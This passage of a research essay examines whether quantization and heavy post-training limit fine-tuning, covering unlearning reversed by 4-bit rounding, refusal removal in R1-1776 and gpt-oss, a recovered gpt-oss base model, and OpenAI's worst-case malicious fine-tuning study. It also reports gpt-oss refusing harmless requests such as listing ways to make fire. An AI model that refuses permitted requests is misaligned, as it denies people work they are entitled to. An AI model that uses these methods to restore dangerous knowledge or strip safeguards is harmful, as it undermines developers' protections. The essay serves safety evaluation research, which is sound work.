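Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to small weight changes. Unlearning methods typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the rest of the model. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the changes in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had unlearned news articles. Weights had moved by about 0.00003 on average, and 83% had not changed at all. The 4-bit grid had a step of about 0.268. By the formula above, about one weight in 9,000 should round to a different value, which agrees with the paper's finding that over 99.9% rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

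The quantization grid was unusually coarse because a single range of values covered a whole weight matrix or even the whole model. More of the fine-tuning changes should survive in the common formats that give each small block of weights its own scale.

The size of an update relative to the grid step can't fully explain whether the update survives rounding. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, unlearning survived 8-bit rounding almost intact, even though the average change was far smaller than the step. On the same range, an 8-bit grid has a step one-sixteenth as large, or about 0.017, which is still more than 500 times the average change. A likely reason is that the few weights that cross a boundary preserve the average direction of the update, and a finer grid adds less noise to it.

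### Eight-bit reversals

R1-1776 lost its new behavior at eight bits, which is surprising because unlearning survived at the same precision. One possible reason is that refusal is nearly all-or-nothing. A small shift in the probability of the first few words can replace a full answer with a refusal, whereas reciting a passage from a novel requires the model to get many words right in a row.

8-bit rounding also weakened newly trained behavior in another experiment. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to converse in a distinctive style and scored the style from 0 to 2. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.215 to 1.709. Rounding to FP8 lowered it to 1.081 or 1.323, depending on how many weights shared a scaling factor, so 58% or 74% of the gain remained, and general ability did not fall.

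Yu and colleagues then searched for the scale that gave the smallest rounding error, normally a sensible choice. The style score fell as low as 0.260, almost back to its starting value. DeepSeek had released the original weights in FP8, and the researchers converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning, so the search may have landed on the grid that the original weights already lay on. If so, the experiment overstates the danger for models whose developers trained and released them at 16 bits.

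Yu and colleagues instead choose the scale that most often keeps a rounded weight on the same side of its value before fine-tuning as the fine-tuned weight. This raised the style score to between 1.505 and 1.761 without further training. They tried the method on only one model with a small dataset, and it requires the weights from before fine-tuning.

### Remedies for unlearning, and later tests

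Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger updates to fewer weights so that unlearning persists after 4-bit quantization. Their method, SURE, trains only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text, at a higher learning rate. When SURE was used with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty, the Harry Potter score after 4-bit quantization was 16.4, compared with 75.6 without SURE.

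SURE also damaged other knowledge. In the same comparison, the quantized model's score on material it was meant to retain fell from 51.3 to 35.5. When combined with gradient ascent and training on other text, SURE cut the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

Later work broadly confirms that four bits can reverse unlearning, but several methods resist it:

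- *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding generally left more of the unwanted material in memory than 8-bit rounding did, in tests on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.
- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that unlearning with LoRA survived 4-bit rounding better than full fine-tuning, although the benefit varied by method and dataset. This is a little surprising, since LoRA is the more limited form of training.
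- *KUDA* (2026) followed the procedure of Zhang and colleagues with a new unlearning method and saw no consistent return of knowledge at eight or four bits.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a partial return. One memory score rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 after 4-bit rounding, but a rounded model retrained without the unwanted text scored 35.4.

Larger updates may not be the only solution. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes its method's robustness to low curvature around the unlearned weights, which lets rounding move them without bringing the knowledge back. The same idea explained why longer-trained versions of OLMo-1B broke more easily. Most of the favorable results come from people presenting a new method, so independent tests would be more convincing. Still, the existing results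 are good evidence that reversal depends on how someone fine-tunes a model and is not inevitable at four bits.

### Testing at both precisions

Marks advises researchers to consider using the same quantization settings for fine-tuning and evaluation. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model at 16 bits should first test it at 16 bits, because only that test shows whether the training worked. Testing it again at the precision users will receive shows whether quantization reverses the change. Rager and colleagues likewise recommend auditing the version of a model that a company deploys.

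The evaluator should also round and test the model from before fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises a chemistry score from 30 to 70 at 16 bits. After rounding, the untuned model scores 28 and the tuned one scores 32. The surviving share of the gain is (32 − 28) ÷ (70 − 30), or 0.1. Rounding barely lowered the untuned model's score but removed nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the rounded models' scores would think that fine-tuning had hardly worked.

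Losing a fine-tuned behavior to quantization doesn't mean the model couldn't learn it. The 16-bit version of R1-1776 had learned to discuss the censored topics before quantization reversed the change. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the same fine-tuned weights scored 1.081 or 1.718 for style depending only on the scale used for rounding, so the model had learned the style and eight bits were enough to store it. These cases show that a newly learned behavior can be highly sensitive to small changes in the weights. If a recovered skill disappears after rounding, the evaluator can train with simulated rounding or store the fine-tuned changes in a separate 16-bit LoRA adapter.

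For unlearned models, the risk is instead that quantization restores dangerous knowledge. A developer who tests only the 16-bit version may conclude that this knowledge is gone, but anyone who downloads the weights can round them to four bits and may get much of it back.

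## gpt-oss: heavy post-training and four-bit weights in one release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download. These models are the closest thing to a natural test of whether fine-tuning still works after heavy post-training and quantization. OpenAI had post-trained them heavily for reasoning, stored most of their weights at about four bits each, and published no base model. Outsiders have since fine-tuned both models with good results. OpenAI also tried to train the larger model to a dangerous level of skill and fell short, but that failure is harder to interpret.

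OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, while the smaller has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, then applied reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind o3, its leading reasoning model earlier in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own safety study of the release, calls this post-training extensive. OpenAI gives no figure for its share of total training, so describing it as "heavy" is a judgment.

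Without a base model, outsiders can't use the remedies that worked on other post-trained models, such as averaging the weights with the base version or fine-tuning the base and transferring the weight changes to the post-trained model. Successful fine-tuning would be evidence that neither heavy post-training nor four-bit weights prevent recovery, but a failure could come from either.

### How four bits become 4.25

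The format of the expert weights, MXFP4, divides them into blocks of 32. Each weight in a block has its own four-bit value, and all 32 share one eight-bit scale:

bits per weight = (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 136 ÷ 32 = 4.25

A four-bit value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and the scale is always a power of two. With a scale of 1/8, the weights 0.70, −0.21 and 0.06 from the earlier rounding example become 0.75, −0.1875 and 0.0625. The permitted values are closer together near zero, so small weights keep more precision than they would on an evenly spaced grid.

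Expert layers hold about 98% of the larger model's parameters and 91% of the smaller one's. The larger model's 114.7 billion expert weights take about 61 GB at 4.25 bits each. If the remaining 2.1 billion weights use 16 bits each, they add about 4 GB, which brings the total to the published file size of 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB). The whole model would take about 234 GB at 16 bits per weight.

OpenAI used this format for the expert weights during post-training, so the weights could adapt to the rounding. Most of the quantized models described earlier were rounded from finished 16-bit models. Nobody outside OpenAI has an unrounded original of gpt-oss, so outsiders can't measure how much capability the rounding removed or calculate a recovery fraction for it.

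Four-bit storage doesn't prevent further training, because developers can first convert the weights to 16 bits. The conversion doesn't restore lost detail, so a weight of 0.75 is still 0.75, but a training step can now change it to 0.748.

### NVIDIA's round trip from four bits to sixteen and back

NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* describes how to fine-tune gpt-oss and still end up with a four-bit model. The developer converts the weights to 16 bits, runs supervised fine-tuning, and then trains a little longer with simulated rounding at a low learning rate. NVIDIA reports that skipping the 16-bit fine-tuning stage gave lower accuracy.

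The company tried this on gpt-oss-20b with two tasks. One was to reason in languages other than English, and the other was to stop refusing harmless requests. The released model had refused, for example, to list five ways of making fire. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4*, an account of the same work that credits NVIDIA's engineers, gives the pass rate at each stage:

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning in other languages | Answering harmless requests |
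|---|---|---|
| As released, four bits | 16% | 30% |
| After supervised fine-tuning, 16 bits | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then simply rounded to four bits | 89% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with simulated rounding, four bits | 100% | 97% |

NVIDIA's post reports 98% for both tasks at the end, which differs slightly from the last row. Either way, a heavily post-trained model with four-bit weights gained more than 65 points on each task, which is not compatible with severely low plasticity.

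In the third row, rounding also partly reversed a fine-tune. The released model already lies on the four-bit grid, so rounding it again changes nothing. The share of the fine-tuning gain that survives rounding is therefore (89 − 16) ÷ (99 − 16), or 0.88, for languages and (59 − 30) ÷ (98 − 30), or 0.43, for refusals. As with R1-1776, refusals came back easily.

The rounding covered only the expert layers, so it left intact any changes that fine-tuning made elsewhere, such as in the attention layers. That may explain why so much of the language training was preserved. A larger loss would not have been surprising, since rounding easily erases small updates to weights that start on the grid. In the example above, a weight of 0.75 would have to fall below 0.625 before its rounded value changed.

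Both tasks changed the model's habits. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, at its medium reasoning setting, averaged 73.5% on an exam translated into 14 languages, so it could already work in other languages but defaulted to reasoning in English. It surely also had the knowledge to explain how to make a fire. A handful of examples restored suppressed behaviors like these in most password-locked models. Neither account reports scores on unrelated skills, so we can't tell whether the training harmed them, and neither applies the same steps to a comparable model.

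NVIDIA also has an interest in the result. It makes the software for the procedure and sells the GPUs that run it, and its post recommends NVFP4, a rival four-bit format for its newer chips. The LMSYS account isn't an independent replication, since it comes partly from the same team. But the starting scores of 16% and 30% were so low that a modest bias in the testing wouldn't change the conclusion.

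### A recovered base model, or an imitation of one?

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who was also working at Meta, tried to undo the post-training. Less than two weeks after the release, he published a version of gpt-oss-20b that continues ordinary text instead of reasoning through a problem and answering it. VentureBeat reports that he first tried prompting, which didn't work. After a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, he treated the task as a small optimization problem. If most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a tiny low-rank correction might restore the old behavior.

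Morris trained a rank-16 LoRA correction on three of the model's layers, using about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The correction has 60,162,048 parameters out of 20,974,919,232, or 0.3%, according to the model's download page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, under Morris's account name, jxm. Training took 1,500 steps of 16 samples each, with samples of up to 8,192 tokens, so it used at most about 197 million tokens. He then merged the correction into the weights.

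The resulting model writes freely, including text the released model would refuse to produce. It still sometimes answers like a polite assistant when the prompt looks like a conversation, and it can still reason in OpenAI's chat format, though less well.

Morris does not claim to have found the base model's weights. He says he has recovered its distribution, meaning the probabilities it would give to each possible next token, "with some error". The error has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

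D = Σ p · log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability the true base model assigns to a token, q is the probability the model under test assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the base model gives two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the post-trained model gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence is about 1.17. If the correction changes the post-trained model's probabilities to 50% each, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

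Only OpenAI can do this calculation for gpt-oss, because only OpenAI has p. Some error is likely because the correction was trained on FineWeb, which is general web text, whereas OpenAI says its own pretraining data emphasized science, coding and general knowledge. The correction therefore pulls the model toward the style of FineWeb and not necessarily toward the original mixture. A fair test would apply the same recipe to a post-trained model whose base version is public, then compare the resulting model's probabilities with the base model's. VentureBeat reports that Morris planned to continue with instruct models such as Qwen's.

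The knowledge in the text almost certainly comes from the original weights. A correction of this size, trained on at most 197 million tokens, could not have taught a model to write fluently about everything. The new version also reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word, and 20,000 web pages are unlikely to have contained them. So the correction makes the model write like a base model, using knowledge that survived post-training. This doesn't show whether post-training erased other knowledge, because a correction like this couldn't restore it.

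*GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*, a forum post, describes a possible example from a role-play test in which models act as an AI reading its company's email. Qwen 30B Instruct and Kimi K2 managed it, but gpt-oss confused its role more than half the time and wrote as other characters. One commenter bet that Morris's version would do as well as Qwen models of similar size once someone trained it to follow instructions again. That result would suggest the skill was suppressed rather than lost, but nobody in the thread reported trying it. The test's setup may partly explain the failures, since o3 and o4-mini had shown the same confusion until researchers changed it.

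### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues estimated how dangerous the 120B model could become if an attacker fine-tuned it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, mostly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI wanted to know whether any version would reach the "High" level in its risk framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help toward creating known biological threats.

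OpenAI compared the fine-tuned models mainly with o3, which it had already placed below the "High" level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average. The hacking version improved slightly on the hardest set of contest problems, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3. In simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached "High" in either field.

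Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open competitors, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest in biology, but at least one competitor came close on most tests. They did no malicious fine-tuning on the competitors and acknowledge that the comparison therefore understates what those models could do.

METR reviewed only the study's method and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its public account and requested one change. At first METR saw a draft of the study with preliminary results from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, rather than gpt-oss. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

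METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six it considered most urgent and only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore can't check how far below those thresholds the model scored, and know only that it scored close to or below o3.

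The researchers trained a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, which they describe as having similar capabilities to the released one, but they don't state its precision. OpenAI may have had more precise copies of the weights than the ones it published. If the researchers trained from those, the study provides little evidence about how four-bit storage affects fine-tuning.

### Why did the fine-tuning gain so little?

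This result may reflect the limit of what the 120B model can do, but the model might also have improved more if its post-training had left it easier to train. The study can't rule out that second explanation, though it can rule out some others for the limited gains.

Anti-refusal training brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while keeping scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline, so refusals were not the obstacle. These results also rule out the extreme forms of damage, since training could clearly change the model and, with a little care over the settings, did not wreck its other skills.

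The evidence that training added new ability is much weaker. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and making better use of a web browser. Neither change could help much with hacking, because the model had never refused those tests and browsing advanced the work only 4% of the time. Most of the failures they saw were general, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early on a promising approach. The researchers weren't surprised, because the model had already had a lot of training in this kind of work and, in their view, had little hidden skill left to bring out.

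The researchers tested only part of the filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Those datasets had not been halved for o4-mini, so the researchers gave it the same anti-refusal training and compared the two models. Both did about equally well on general tests and on biology, which makes the halving an unlikely cause of the low ceiling. But the models also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't cover the removal of hazardous documents. The researchers say that training on those documents might have produced further gains.

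The other ordinary explanations remain open:

- **Size.** The model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so its lead could simply reflect a larger network.
- **Synthetic data.** VentureBeat reported critics' belief that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss largely on text written by other models, which would make it strong in math and coding but weak in general knowledge. The study didn't vary this.
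- **Training budget.** Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and patchy, and their tools as basic. More of either might have raised the scores.

Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions did not improve the hacking scores, which fits low plasticity better than the other results do. Overconfidence held back reinforcement learning on the over-tuned checkpoints, but it doesn't explain a failure to learn from correct examples. A small or unsuitable set of examples could also explain the result, though. Outside hacking, the clearest case of resistance to training was finding errors in laboratory protocols, where the model stayed below human experts even after targeted practice. o3 had also fallen short of the experts on this task, so the shortfall need not mean that anything was wrong with gpt-oss.

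To test for low plasticity, the researchers would have needed to give the same biology and hacking training to a model with lighter post-training and compare the gains. They didn't have the capacity to do this for every comparison model. The preliminary o4-mini results that METR saw would have helped, but the published comparison with o4-mini covers only the anti-refusal training. Because o4-mini is also a heavily post-trained reasoning model, it would be a better control for the effect of four-bit weights than for the effect of post-training.

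### gpt-oss and Qwen3 under nearly the same training

Practitioners disagree about how well gpt-oss responds to further training. In a Hacker News discussion of reinforcement learning on the model, one participant claimed that most attempts at further post-training fail because the new data is worse than the original developer's. This person said that even training 0.001% of a model's parameters had caused forgetting in their own experiments. Developers of the fine-tuning tool Unsloth replied that reinforcement learning could solve many new problems, and another participant said that only such training had made a difference in two years of work on computer-use software. None of them offered a controlled comparison, and most of the claims concerned open models in general.

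Something closer to a controlled comparison came in February 2026 from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Their joint team, Swallow, adapted both gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 models to Japanese. The recipe was nearly the same for both families: further pretraining on a mixture of Japanese, English, math and code, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on math problems. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) and Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) report the gains on JamC-QA, a test of knowledge about Japan:

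| Model | Starting point | Further pretraining | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | post-trained | 400 billion tokens | 13.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | post-trained | 400 billion tokens | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | post-trained | 200 billion tokens | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | base model | 200 billion tokens | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | base model | 200 billion tokens | 4.6 |

The gpt-oss models gained about three times as much as Qwen3-32B, which also started from a post-trained version. They trained on twice as much text, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if only half of their gain came from the first 200 billion tokens, they would have gained 6.5 and 5.7 points by then, more than Qwen3-32B did. They may also have had more to learn because they started with less knowledge of Japan. The gains for the base models aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen3-8B's is measured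 against Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same base. Still, these results don't suggest that gpt-oss learns new facts less readily than a comparable model.

The team trained at higher precision than MXFP4. A Hugging Face note by someone who converted the retrained model, *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1 8bit mlx*, describes its weights as 16-bit. The comparison therefore concerns weights that had once been rounded to four bits, like those any outsider gets when downloading gpt-oss.

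Math scores improved even more, but much of the gain could come from longer reasoning. On two years of problems from AIME, an American math competition, the 20B model gained 23.3 points and the 120B model 15.0. According to tokyotech-llm's *GPT-OSS-Swallow* (2026), the team's download page, all these scores are from the medium reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, switching from medium to high raised the average over the same two years by about 16 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, without any additional training. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to reason for longer at the medium setting, which would count as successfully eliciting an ability they already had.

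The 120B model, however, lost 8.6 points on the English version of GPQA. The team hasn't established why, though it suspects the decoding method used in the test. High sensitivity is another possible cause, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, which started from a base model, also fell below its baseline on many English tasks. The gpt-oss models also had an advantage because gpt-oss-120b generated the answers and reasoning used for supervised fine-tuning, so the training data was closer to their style than to that of the Qwen3 models.

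Few evaluators could train on 400 billion tokens, as the Swallow team did. Morris used at most 197 million, about one two-thousandth as many, and a typical elicitation run is also tiny by comparison. The Swallow results are good evidence that OpenAI's post-training and four-bit weights did not leave gpt-oss permanently unable to learn. They don't show how much it would learn from a few hundred examples, and nobody appears to have compared it with a lightly post-trained model on that test.
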